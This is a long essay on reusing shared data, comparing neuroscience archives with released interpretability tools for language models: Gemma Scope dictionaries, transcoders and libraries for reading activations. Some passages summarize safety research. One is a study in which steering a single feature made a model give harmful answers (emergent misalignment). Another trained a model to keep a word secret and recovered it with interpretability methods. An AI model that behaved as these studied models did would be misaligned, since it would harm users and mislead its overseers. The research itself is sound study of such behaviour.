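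Concentration of reuse matters because an archive pays to keep every dataset, including those nobody reuses. DANDI's NIH funding up to June 2024 comes to about $13,000 for each of the 640 public datasets it then held. If people reused only 19% of them, the share recorded at CRCNS, the cost would be roughly $70,000 per reused dataset, not counting depositors' time. The actual cost is probably lower, because the CRCNS share is a minimum. Some waste is unavoidable, since nobody knows in advance which datasets will be useful.

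In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) tested whether AI coding agents could reduce the time it takes to understand somebody else's dataset. They gave Claude Code and Codex the data, code and papers from eight studies of mice. The agents had to convert each dataset into a common layout for predicting behaviour from neural activity. Each agent tried each dataset three times.

Every run produced usable files, and most individual decisions were sound. But only 11 of the 48 runs matched the researchers' solution on every measured outcome. Some mismatches were harmless, such as using seconds instead of minutes, while others were serious and hard to notice. In one run on the Allen imaging survey, the agent averaged the activity over such long intervals that much of its variation disappeared. The predictions improved, so someone who checked only the final score would have preferred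 the faulty version.

Newer models and better instructions raised the average score for individual decisions to 91%, but some runs still contained errors. The agents did no better with NWB files or data from the big consortia than with individual laboratories' own formats, although eight datasets are too few to be conclusive. Zhang and Branson think working analysis code is the most important thing to release with a dataset, because it shows how the dataset's creators used the data.

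### A microprocessor studied like a brain

A deeper objection is that neuroscience may not be short of data. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard analysis methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that was used in early home computers and game consoles. The earlier Visual6502 project had photographed the chip, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator. This let Jonas and Kording record every transistor without noise while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. They hoped the analysis would lead towards the kind of explanation engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and moves numbers between a few specialised parts.

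*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes removing each transistor from a simulated chip in turn, as neuroscientists destroy or silence parts of the brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games used as tests. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not for others. A neuroscientist might conclude that some of these were specialised for *Donkey Kong*, although they perform elementary operations that any program could use.

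Other methods also found patterns that were real but unhelpful. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. A test of whether one part's past activity helps predict another's correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, where the chip does arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but this didn't explain how the chip computes anything.

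Their results "hit a nerve" among neuroscientists, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. A similar idea had already appeared in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, in which a fictional neuropsychologist studies computers damaged by hammer blows and learns that the video card is necessary for video.

The experiment has limits, many of which Jonas and Kording point out. They recorded only the start of each game, and a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been running a program that only added numbers. Brains also differ from chips in ways that could make the same methods work better on brains. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster describes an experiment on young zebrafish in which destroying small groups of neurons usually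 changed how the fish swam without stopping it. Removing a transistor, by contrast, tends to crash a game or do nothing.

Benster also suggests a method that Jonas and Kording did not try. An investigator could change the voltage on one transistor and watch the result, then do the same with a few at once, and gradually work out the logic gates, the adders and the larger parts. This is hard to do in the brain because nobody knows what the equivalent parts are or whether they form a neat hierarchy.

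Other replies concern what would count as success. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that understanding a circuit means having a faithful description much shorter than the circuit, so a complete simulation would not qualify, however accurate. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes the failure to the lack of a prior theory about which structures do which jobs.

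Shared recordings still have uses. Jonas and Kording's study depended on the map and simulator that Visual6502 had made, so it is itself a good example of building on a shared resource. But the study does count against the hope that understanding will follow once the archives are big enough. Benster's step-by-step method would also need new experiments, because researchers can't stimulate a neuron in a finished recording, though archived data can help them decide which neurons to stimulate.

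## Releasing sparse-autoencoder dictionaries

Anyone can generate as many activations as they need from a language model once its developer publishes the weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training, so interpretability researchers have little reason to share recordings of them. Instead, they share dictionaries, which are the lists of features that sparse autoencoders learn.

### The arithmetic of a sparse autoencoder

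Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the type of sparse autoencoder that Google DeepMind used for its first large release. An activation is a list of numbers, x. The encoder turns it into a much longer list, f, with one number for each feature:

f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc and the offsets b_enc give each feature a score. JumpReLU compares the score with that feature's own threshold, θ. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and any other score becomes zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

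x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices, offsets and thresholds to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second term, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, which researchers call L0, and λ is the penalty for each active feature.

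Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (3.2, 3.9, 2), and the dictionary has four features. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the offsets are zero and every threshold is 1. A feature's score is then the sum of each number in the activation times the matching number in the feature's direction.

| Feature | Direction | Score | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
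| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.04 | 5.04 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| C | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.22 | 0 |
| D | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.74 | 0 |

The decoder returns 5.04 × A + 2 × B = (3.024, 4.032, 2), which is close to the original. The squared error is 0.048, so with λ at 0.1 the loss is 0.048 + 0.2 = 0.248. Keeping C would make the reconstruction perfect, but the penalty for three features would raise the loss to 0.3, so the description with two is better. D gets a positive score only because its direction overlaps with A's, and including it would increase the error.

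### How the pieces correspond to neural data

The decoder's sum resembles Kilosort's model of a recording, which adds up templates of various sizes. This suggests the following correspondence:

| Recording neurons | Studying a language model |
|---|---|
| Raw voltages | Open weights, from which anyone can regenerate the activations |
| A spike sorter | The program that trains the autoencoder |
| Templates | The dictionary |
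| Spike times and unit numbers | Which features are active on each word, and how strongly |
| Metadata | The model version, layer, training text and sparsity |

Open weights are interpretability's equivalent of raw recordings, and a dictionary is closer to a set of sorted units than to raw data. It depends on one group's processing decisions, and another group could get a different list of features from the same activations.

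A dictionary made by one group works for everyone who studies the same language model, because every copy of the model is identical. Templates from one mouse, by contrast, are of little use for the next, because the probe ends up beside different neurons.

Lieberum and colleagues needed about 110 terabytes to store the activations from one place in a mid-sized model while it read 8 billion tokens, or pieces of words. A Neuropixels probe would take more than 1,300 hours to record that much raw voltage data. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storing them helped while the team was training many dictionaries on the same activations, but someone outside the project who wants to examine a few thousand sentences can generate the activations as needed.

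Outsiders can't exactly repeat the training of Google's dictionaries, because Google used text similar to Gemma's own training data, which isn't public. They can train a new dictionary on other text, but they can't check how much the original depended on Google's choice of text.

### What a maker has to choose

The choice of model determines who can use a dictionary. Some of the best-known early dictionaries described proprietary models, so outsiders could read about the features but not experiment with them. Google built Gemma Scope for its open Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer of the 2B and 9B models, which have about 2 and 9 billion weights, and three layers of the 27B model. It has more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and more than 30 million features in total. Lieberum and colleagues used over a fifth as much computing to build it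 as OpenAI used to train its 2020 language model, GPT-3. Few university groups would have had the resources for this, and the same is true of the Allen Institute's surveys.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, released in December 2025, that covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the release, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. The stored data is more than a hundred times the amount in the DANDI archive.

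**Layers.** Developers can train a dictionary on the output of a layer's attention heads, the output of its MLP (the part that processes each token separately), or the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. Google trained dictionaries on all three for every layer of Gemma 3, because researchers need every layer to trace a computation through the model. It offered a wider choice of dictionaries at four depths.

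Gemma Scope 2 also has transcoders for every layer, whereas the first release had them for only one model. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it describes what the MLP does, while an autoencoder describes what is present at one point. Some transcoders have a direct linear path from input to output, so their features only have to account for the rest of the computation. Cross-layer transcoders follow features through the whole model, but doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples their size. Google made them only for the two smallest models.

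The width of a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, meaning the number of features it contains, ranges from about 16,000 to a million. A wider dictionary reconstructs activations better and captures features that a narrow one misses. But it may break a general feature into several specialised ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A user who finds a feature for one kind of legal text can't assume that the dictionary has one for legal text in general.

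No single level of sparsity suits everyone, because having more active features makes the reconstruction more accurate but gives a person more to read. In Gemma Scope 2, the sparsity penalty depends on how far the number of active features (L0) is from a target, so Google could offer versions with about 10, 50, 100 or 150 active features.

A dictionary can be trained on a base model, which continues text, or on a chat model, which has had further training to answer users. The first Gemma Scope release consisted almost entirely of base dictionaries. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues made chat dictionaries by training each base dictionary further on Gemma's answers to real users' prompts. This was faster than training from scratch and makes the base and chat dictionaries easier to compare.

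**Documentation.** Users need to know at least which model and layer a dictionary belongs to. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one chat model, explains the folders and recommends a medium sparsity and a width of 64,000 or 256,000 for most purposes. A settings file accompanies each dictionary. The page appears to contain two mistakes. One sentence attributes the dictionaries to the 270-million-weight base model, and the sample code specifies layer 12 in a folder that, according to the technical paper, has only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Both are probably harmless, since a user would soon notice if the file didn't load.

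### What the second release set out to fix

Google DeepMind's announcement says that a technique called Matryoshka training "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope", but doesn't list the flaws. The two technical papers give a better idea of what they are.

One problem was that the wider dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* (2024) had a cluster of features that were active far too often. A feature that is active on a large share of words reveals little about any particular word. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty for such features, and report that none of the features they checked in the new dictionaries is active more than 10% of the time.

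Feature splitting was another problem. Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from only the first part of the feature list, then from a longer part, and finally from the whole list. The early features have to work without the later ones, so they should stay general. In the finished dictionaries, the early features are active more often, as expected. But McDougall and colleagues still list as an open question whether the technique helps resolve feature splitting, so the word "resolves" in the announcement seems too strong.

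The second release fills the gaps in the first one's coverage. The first had dictionaries for only one chat model, at three layers, and no single dictionary spanned several layers. That made it hard to study behaviour such as refusing a harmful request, which develops in chat training and may involve many layers.

### Releases by other groups

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists dictionaries from OpenAI, EleutherAI, Fudan University, Alibaba and several individuals, and lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) describes the dictionary that the company Goodfire released in January 2025 for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the larger models on the list.

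*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the biggest release of that year among these sources and covers every layer of seven models. Six are base versions, and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is available only as a chat version, so these files alone can't be used to compare the base and chat versions of the same model. As with Gemma Scope, the training text came from the company's private collection.

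The Qwen team also published its own applications. In one, a model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the active features, found one associated with Chinese text, and suppressed it, which kept the answer in English.

Individuals have released dictionaries too. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* describes a set covering every layer of Gemma 4 31B, a model one generation newer than those Gemma Scope 2 covers. The set includes labels that two language models wrote independently, but only for 50 selected features per layer, about 0.1% of the total. Most users will therefore still have to work out what their features mean.

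| Release | Models | Layers | Features per dictionary | Active at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, three sizes | All for 2B and 9B, three for 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | Varies |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes | All | 16,000 to 1 million | About 10 to 150 |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Kruger | Gemma 4 31B | All 60 | 43,008 | 64 |

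*Qwen-Scope* and Kruger's set use TopK, which is a simpler rule than JumpReLU and keeps a fixed number of the highest scores. JumpReLU lets the number vary, so a complicated word can have more active features than a simple one.

### Names that a model recognises

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope to study why language models invent facts. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, and looked for features that distinguished the two in all four categories. One was active on familiar names such as "Michael Jordan", and another on unfamiliar ones such as "Michael Joordan".

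To test whether the second feature affected the model's behaviour, they added its direction to the 2B chat model's activations while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. The model then declined to answer almost every time. They repeated the test with ten random features for comparison. The corresponding effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, for which they used Fudan University's Llama Scope dictionaries. Adding the direction for known names to the 2B model reduced its refusals only slightly.

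Two of this study's four authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped make Gemma Scope, and the other two had tested it before release. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote another early study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), in which they and their colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word and used autoencoders, among other methods, to discover it. Both studies are borderline cases of reuse if reuse strictly means new analysis by people who did not make the resource.

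### Features behind harmful behaviour

A clearer case is *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues in Bonn. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on narrowly bad advice can start to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Researchers discovered this phenomenon only after the first Gemma Scope came out.

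They trained two copies of each of four models, one on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and the other on good advice in the same field. They ran both copies on 44 prompts and ranked features by how much more active they were in the harmful copy. They then chose top-ranked features whose labels, taken from Neuronpedia where possible, suggested things such as manipulation or mockery. They added each chosen feature's direction to a model trained on good advice and had a language model grade 240 answers.

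The strongest feature, number 16410 in a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, made 62% of the answers harmful but still coherent, compared with at most 35% from harmful training itself. Only a fifth of the candidates had any such effect, but the labels helped. In the three models for which Vetter and colleagues report a comparison, the chosen features produced average rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, while features picked at random from the same top 200 produced 0.2% or less.

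Andy Arditi and a colleague, who had made the Llama and Qwen dictionaries, had already reported four of the effective features. Because both groups used the same files, they could recognise the features by number. If each had trained its own dictionary, they would have had to work out whether two similar labels referred to the same feature.

Shared dictionaries also let people check earlier claims. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used Gemma Scope to test features that seemed to respond to reasoning. It first checked whether words associated with reasoning could activate the features on their own, then had a language model search for other explanations for 40 features that passed this check. None of the 40 met the criteria for genuine reasoning features.

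### No count of reuse

Nobody seems to have counted how many studies use released dictionaries. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page states that downloads are not tracked, but the page holds no dictionaries, so a download count there would mean little. In neuroscience, the Allen team counted 104 papers using released data.

Researchers have reused several releases. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used transcoders from four sources. Three had open licences, and the study used the fourth with its author's permission, much as neuroscientists once had to ask for recordings. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2. In *ProbeSAE*, Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026) further trained Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries to detect toxicity and sentiment, and published the results for download.

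### When the model is replaced

The Allen Institute released its first imaging data in 2016, and researchers still analyse them because the mouse visual cortex hasn't changed since. Developers replace language models quickly. Gemma 2 came out in 2024, Gemma 3 in 2025 and Gemma 4 by 2026. Each has different weights, so dictionaries for one don't describe the activations of the next. Neuronpedia's Gemma 4 dictionaries come from an individual researcher rather than from Google (Chanin, *Gemma 4 SAEs*).

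An old dictionary still describes its model as well as it did on release, because the model's weights are fixed. Vetter and colleagues used Gemma Scope, released in 2024, to study Gemma 2 in 2026. But fewer people care about Gemma 2 over time, especially if the behaviour they want to study appears only in newer models.

Changing a model's weights can also make its dictionary less accurate, but chat training usually does little damage. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues replaced a chat model's activations with dictionary reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Dictionaries trained on the base model did almost as well as ones trained on the chat model, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The team suggests that chat training mostly changes how strongly a model uses its old features, and adds some new ones that matter less for prediction.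 If so, dictionaries trained on the base model may still be inadequate for studying the new features.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) found a similar pattern in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries trained on the base model worked well in the chat version except at the deepest layer. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary on both the base and chat versions of a model to study how chat training changes the features.

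### Moving a dictionary to another model

Moving a dictionary between different models is harder. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a linear conversion between the activations of a small model and a larger one from the same family, then used it to convert the small model's dictionary directly. Dictionaries converted from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left 21% to 42% of the variation unexplained, which is too much for most purposes. This is partly because a converted dictionary can't represent directions that exist only in the larger model.

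A converted dictionary was more useful as a starting point for further training. In a test on two small models, starting from one took 30% to 50% less computing to reach a given high level of accuracy than training from scratch. For small dictionaries, however, learning the conversion could take more computing than it saved.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, converted activations from four models, made by different companies, into one common form and trained a single dictionary on it. They then connected a fifth model by learning only its conversion, leaving the dictionary unchanged. On the same text, the overlap between the active features of any two models averaged about 0.6, where 1 means identical sets. With 32 features active in each model, that corresponds to about 24 in common, compared with almost none expected by chance.

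This is the best evidence so far that a dictionary can outlast the model it was trained on. But Kim and colleagues first excluded models whose activations didn't match well. The candidates fell into two groups, with matching scores of at least 90% or at most 5%, and a future model could fall into the low-scoring group. The researchers also had to train a new dictionary for the common form, so their result doesn't show that the existing Gemma Scope files would work on Gemma 4.

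### Recipes, code and labels

When a dictionary becomes obsolete, the recipe used to train it can largely be reused. McDougall and colleagues kept most of the methods from the first Gemma Scope, including the learning rate and batch size, and adapted its code and tutorial. *Qwen-Scope* took methods for avoiding unused features and handling extreme activations from published work by other groups. Code has been reused mainly within teams, much as successive versions of Kilosort built on one another, and Google did not release the training code for the first Gemma Scope.

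Labels carry over least well to a new dictionary. Each label belongs to a numbered feature in a particular dictionary, and feature 16410 in a new one could represent anything. Further training of an existing dictionary may preserve many of the old meanings, and Kim and colleagues' common dictionary keeps its numbering when a new model is added. A dictionary trained from scratch needs new labels. Language models can now do much of the labeling, but Vetter and colleagues still had to select their candidates by hand.

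## Reading and changing model activations with common libraries

To use a released dictionary, a researcher has to run the language model, read the activations at the point in the model that the dictionary was trained on, and sometimes put altered activations back. Shared libraries do this with hooks, which are small functions attached to named points in the model. When the model reaches one of these points, the hook copies or replaces the activations, and the model continues with the result. Researchers copy activations to see what the model has computed so far and replace them to see how later layers use that information.

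### Switching off one feature

SAELens is a Python library for training and loading sparse autoencoders. SAELens' *Usage Guide* has code for a small experiment with the model Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope dictionary:

1. Load the model. Each of its activations in the residual stream is a list of 2,304 numbers.
2. Load a matching dictionary. The guide uses one with about 16,000 features, trained on the residual stream after layer 12.
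3. Run a sentence such as "The capital of France is", pass the layer 12 activations to the encoder, and list the features that are not zero.
4. Run the sentence again with a hook that sets one feature to zero, rebuilds the activations from the remaining features and lets the model continue.
5. Compare the probabilities that the two runs give to each possible next word.

The comparison in step 5 is easy to get wrong, because a dictionary never rebuilds activations perfectly. In the earlier example with four features, the dictionary rebuilt the activation (3.2, 3.9, 2) as (3.024, 4.032, 2). Feature B accounts only for the last number, but switching it off gives (3.024, 4.032, 0), which differs from the original in all three numbers.

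SAELens can calculate what the dictionary missed, here (0.176, −0.132, 0), and add it back as an error term. The result is (3.2, 3.9, 0), and any change in the output then comes from B. The guide's sample code for switching off features leaves out the error term. Anyone who copies it should compare the result with a run with the dictionary attached and every feature left on.

### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

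Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, one of the most popular libraries for reading and changing model activations. Until version 3, its developers rewrote each supported model in a common form, so the same script could read the same point in any of these models under the same name. This matters when researchers compare models, because if an effect appears in Gemma but not in Llama, they need to know that the difference isn't just in the scripts.

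But adding each new type of model took a lot of work, and any mistake in the rewriting could change the results. NNsight, from a team at Northeastern University, avoids the rewriting by wrapping the developer's original code. According to the National Deep Inference Fabric's (NDIF) *nnsight*, it works with any PyTorch model, and users write ordinary Python inside a block that runs along with the model. The same code can run on a laptop or, with one changed setting, on NDIF, a service that keeps large models loaded on shared machines. A university group can therefore experiment on a model too big for its own hardware.

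The drawback is that users have to work with each developer's names for the parts of a model. For example, the list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama (Dumas, 2025). Dumas's library, nnterp, gives such parts uniform names while NNsight runs the model's original code.

TransformerLens has since moved in the same direction. In *TransformerLens 3.0* (April 2026), Larson announced that the library now wraps the original models and uses an adapter for each architecture to supply the uniform names. It supports 48 architectures and some 9,000 models, up from about two dozen model families at the release of version 2. The old rewritten models still work, but Larson intends to remove them in the next major version.

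Developers now seem to prefer using a model's original code and adding uniform names on top, but speed gives them a new reason to depart from that code. Neuronpedia, the website for browsing features, now has its own engine. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports that for one large model the engine processes over 40 times as much text in a given time as HuggingFace's Transformers library, the usual source of original model code. The engine is faster because it runs on vLLM, a program that serves models quickly. vLLM has its own versions of the models, so the team had to compare the engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of other libraries.

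| Project | Main use | How it runs models |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Reading and changing activations | Rewrote them until version 2, wraps the originals in version 3 |
| NNsight and NDIF | Reading and changing activations, locally or remotely | Wraps the originals |
| SAELens | Training and loading dictionaries | Through TransformerLens, NNsight or plain PyTorch |
| Neuronpedia | Browsing, labelling and testing features in a browser | Its own engine since August 2026 |

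Neuronpedia is the only one of the four that people can use without programming. Its page for a feature shows texts on which the feature is active, the words it makes more likely, and usually a label written by a language model. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a way to improve these labels. Older methods mostly used the words on which a feature was active, and labelled one feature "citation numbers". The new method also uses the word that comes next, which for this feature was always "8", so the label became "say 8". Lin acknowledges that the method may miss patterns that extend over longer passages.

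### Names and positions

Some incompatibilities are inconvenient but safe because they produce an error message. For instance, the SAELens guide and McDougall and colleagues give different release names for the residual-stream dictionaries of the same Gemma 3 chat model. If one of the names is wrong, the dictionary won't load and the user will look for the right one.

Silent errors do more harm. TransformerLens numbers layers from zero, so its "layer 12" is the thirteenth, and it gives a layer's input and output different names. Because every activation in the residual stream has the same length, a dictionary will run on activations from the wrong layer without raising an error. Activations in neighbouring layers are also fairly similar, so many of the active features may still look sensible. The best warning signs are a poor reconstruction and an unusual number of active features.

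Changes in the underlying software can have the same effect. Layers of Llama and Qwen models used to return a tuple whose first item held the activations for all the prompts. Since version 4.54 of the Transformers library, they have returned the activations directly. Code that still takes the first item now gets the activations for only the first prompt. A script meant to suppress a feature in 20 prompts might change only one of them, and the feature would appear to have about a twentieth of its real effect.

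Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. His library caught the problem on the first day because it runs a few tests whenever it loads a model. The tests check, for example, that activations have the expected shape and that changing them affects the output.

### Scaling

TransformerLens used to adjust a model's weights by default when loading it. According to the library's migration guide, one adjustment centred the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the numbers in each activation averaged zero. This doesn't change the predictions of a model such as GPT-2, because every layer subtracts the average from its input anyway.

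It can completely change what a dictionary finds, however. The activation (3.2, 3.9, 2) has an average of about 3.03, so centring turns it into (0.17, 0.87, −1.03). The four features' scores change as follows:

| Feature | Score on the original | Score after centring | Active after centring (threshold 1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.04 | 0.79 | No |
| B | 2.00 | −1.03 | No |
| C | 0.22 | −0.39 | No |
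| D | 0.74 | 1.35 | Yes |

A researcher would conclude that the activation contained D when it actually contained A and B, and the model's output would not reveal the mistake.

SAELens's developers warn that the default weight processing in earlier versions of TransformerLens "may break your SAE" and recommend a loading command that skips it. TransformerLens 3 does not change the weights unless the user asks for the old processing. This default is better for SAEs, but older analyses that relied on the processed weights will give different numbers unless the user turns on a compatibility mode.

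Some dictionaries also need activations rescaled to a standard size, because they were trained on rescaled activations. If someone forgets this and the activations are twice as large as they should be, D's score doubles from 0.74 to 1.48 and D switches on when it should not.

### The first token

Language models often have extremely large activations at the first position of a text, which carry little information about its meaning. ShayanShamsi posted an example in *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match* while adapting a Neuronpedia tutorial to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma Scope dictionary had 5,245 active features at the first position and roughly 50 to 150 at the others. The dictionary was trained on the base model, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a difference between positions.

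One such position can badly distort an average. If a ten-token text had 5,245 active features at the first position and 100 at each of the other nine, the average would be (5,245 + 900) ÷ 10, or about 615 per token. A search for the strongest features in a text could also return mostly features from the first position.

The usual remedy is to ignore the first position, but libraries don't always put the same thing there. TransformerLens normally adds a marker at the start of the text, but its *Releases* list a change in version 2.11 that turned this off by default for Qwen models. After that change, a script that discards the first position would discard the first piece of text when run on those models. Whether the marker should be there depends on how the dictionary was trained, so SAELens stores this setting with the dictionary. According to SAELens' *Releases* (2025), the library's example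 notebooks read the setting from the wrong place until a fix in October 2025.

### Numerical differences

The same model can also give slightly different activations in two libraries because their code rounds numbers or orders calculations differently. Most of these differences are harmless, but a dictionary's thresholds can magnify them. With a threshold of 1, a feature that scores 1.01 in one library and 0.99 in another is active only in the first.

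Larger differences come from bugs. The release notes for TransformerLens 2.10 describe a great improvement in the accuracy of its models, so earlier results came from less faithful copies. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, louislichen reported that a prompt gave different results when run alone than when run with others. A similar bug in TransformerLens involved padding, the filler that makes prompts the same length. A proposed patch solved the problem in TransformerLens but not in circuit-tracer, a program built on it. An experimenter with this bug might see an effect change after splitting the same prompts into smaller batches.

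A mistake in a popular library can affect many groups at once, as with Kilosort's missing spikes. But such mistakes should be easier to find in interpretability than in neuroscience, because anyone can run the same model in two libraries and compare every number. Lin's team found several incorrect outputs in other libraries while checking interp-engine this way. Larson's team now tests each TransformerLens adapter against the original model and publishes the results.

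### Conventions instead of a schema

Interpretability researchers have a formal schema for one kind of file, the attribution graph, which is a diagram of how features lead to a model's answer. Neuronpedia based the schema on Anthropic's data format, and its website has a validator that lists errors and missing fields.

People mostly follow the conventions of popular libraries for dictionaries and activations. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* defines the field for a dictionary's position in the model as the name of a TransformerLens hook. candle-mi, a separate library in another programming language, takes its names from TransformerLens too. But EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses names such as `layers.10` in its own library.

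The library's maintainers can change a convention of this kind. In version 3, TransformerLens changed the preferred name for the input to the first layer from `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` to `blocks.0.hook_in`. The old name still works, but Larson may remove such aliases in version 4. Someone would then have to translate the old names in the settings of any dictionaries that use them.

No one enforces complete metadata either. On Neuronpedia, the page for one GPT-2 feature lists the dictionary's hook point, training text, number format and context size, but the page for a Gemma 2 27B feature shows "No Configuration Found" along with the path to the file.

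Interpretability research probably doesn't need a standard as elaborate as NWB. If a dictionary's settings omit the layer, a user can try the dictionary on every layer and see where it reconstructs the activations best, whereas a laboratory that loses the electrode positions for an old recording may never recover them. Model designs also change quickly, so a detailed schema would need constant revision. Neuronpedia's engine, for example, already has to support models with several residual streams.

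A short required record would still save a lot of trouble. It could contain the exact model version, the position, any rescaling, how the first token is treated, and a test sentence with the features that should be active on it. A program could run the sentence whenever someone loads the dictionary and report any mismatch. The tests in nnterp and TransformerLens can't do this because they check the model without the dictionary.

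### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Despite these problems, developers have built several layers of tools on top of one another. Google released transcoders for Gemma 2 2B as part of *Gemma Scope* in 2024. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source program that uses transcoders to work out how a model arrived at its next word. It runs on TransformerLens by default, and its method comes from earlier work at Anthropic.

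The program records which transcoder features are active in each layer. It then fixes the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and the scaling within each layer. With these fixed, a feature's score before its threshold is applied is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the input words and the transcoders' errors. If an earlier feature has a strength of 5 and its connection to a later one has a weight of 0.4, it adds 2 to the later feature's score. The program calculates these contributions, drops the weakest and draws the rest as a graph.

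Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. It can also leave out important steps when the transcoders' errors are large.

Hanna and colleagues used Google's transcoders to study how Gemma continues the Spanish sentence "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). Gemma normally wrote "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the features for Spanish to minus two times their original values, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics".

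They also examined a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this time with transcoders they had trained themselves. The graph included features for Texas, which suggested that the model worked out the state before naming its capital. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and features for California by 10. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This shows that the features can control the answer. But multipliers this large may push activations well outside their usual range, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how much the features normally contribute.

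Neuronpedia made circuit-tracer available in a browser, again using Google's transcoders, and by June 2025 its users had generated almost 5,000 graphs. Researchers at EleutherAI and Goodfire uploaded graphs of other models. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuit-tracer can now also run on NNsight. This lets it work with any model in the Transformers library, if someone has transcoders for the model and writes a short mapping of its parts. A team at Fudan University has since put a form of circuit tracing that includes attention on Neuronpedia.

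Each of these steps used an earlier product directly, so the sequence meets the strict definition of building on shared work. The number of graphs is weaker evidence, because many probably came from people trying out the website. In late 2025, the tools were more developed than the research that used them. Hanna and colleagues wrote at the time that nobody had yet used circuits to study refusals or jailbreaks systematically, although case studies existed.

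### Maintainers, funders and closed models

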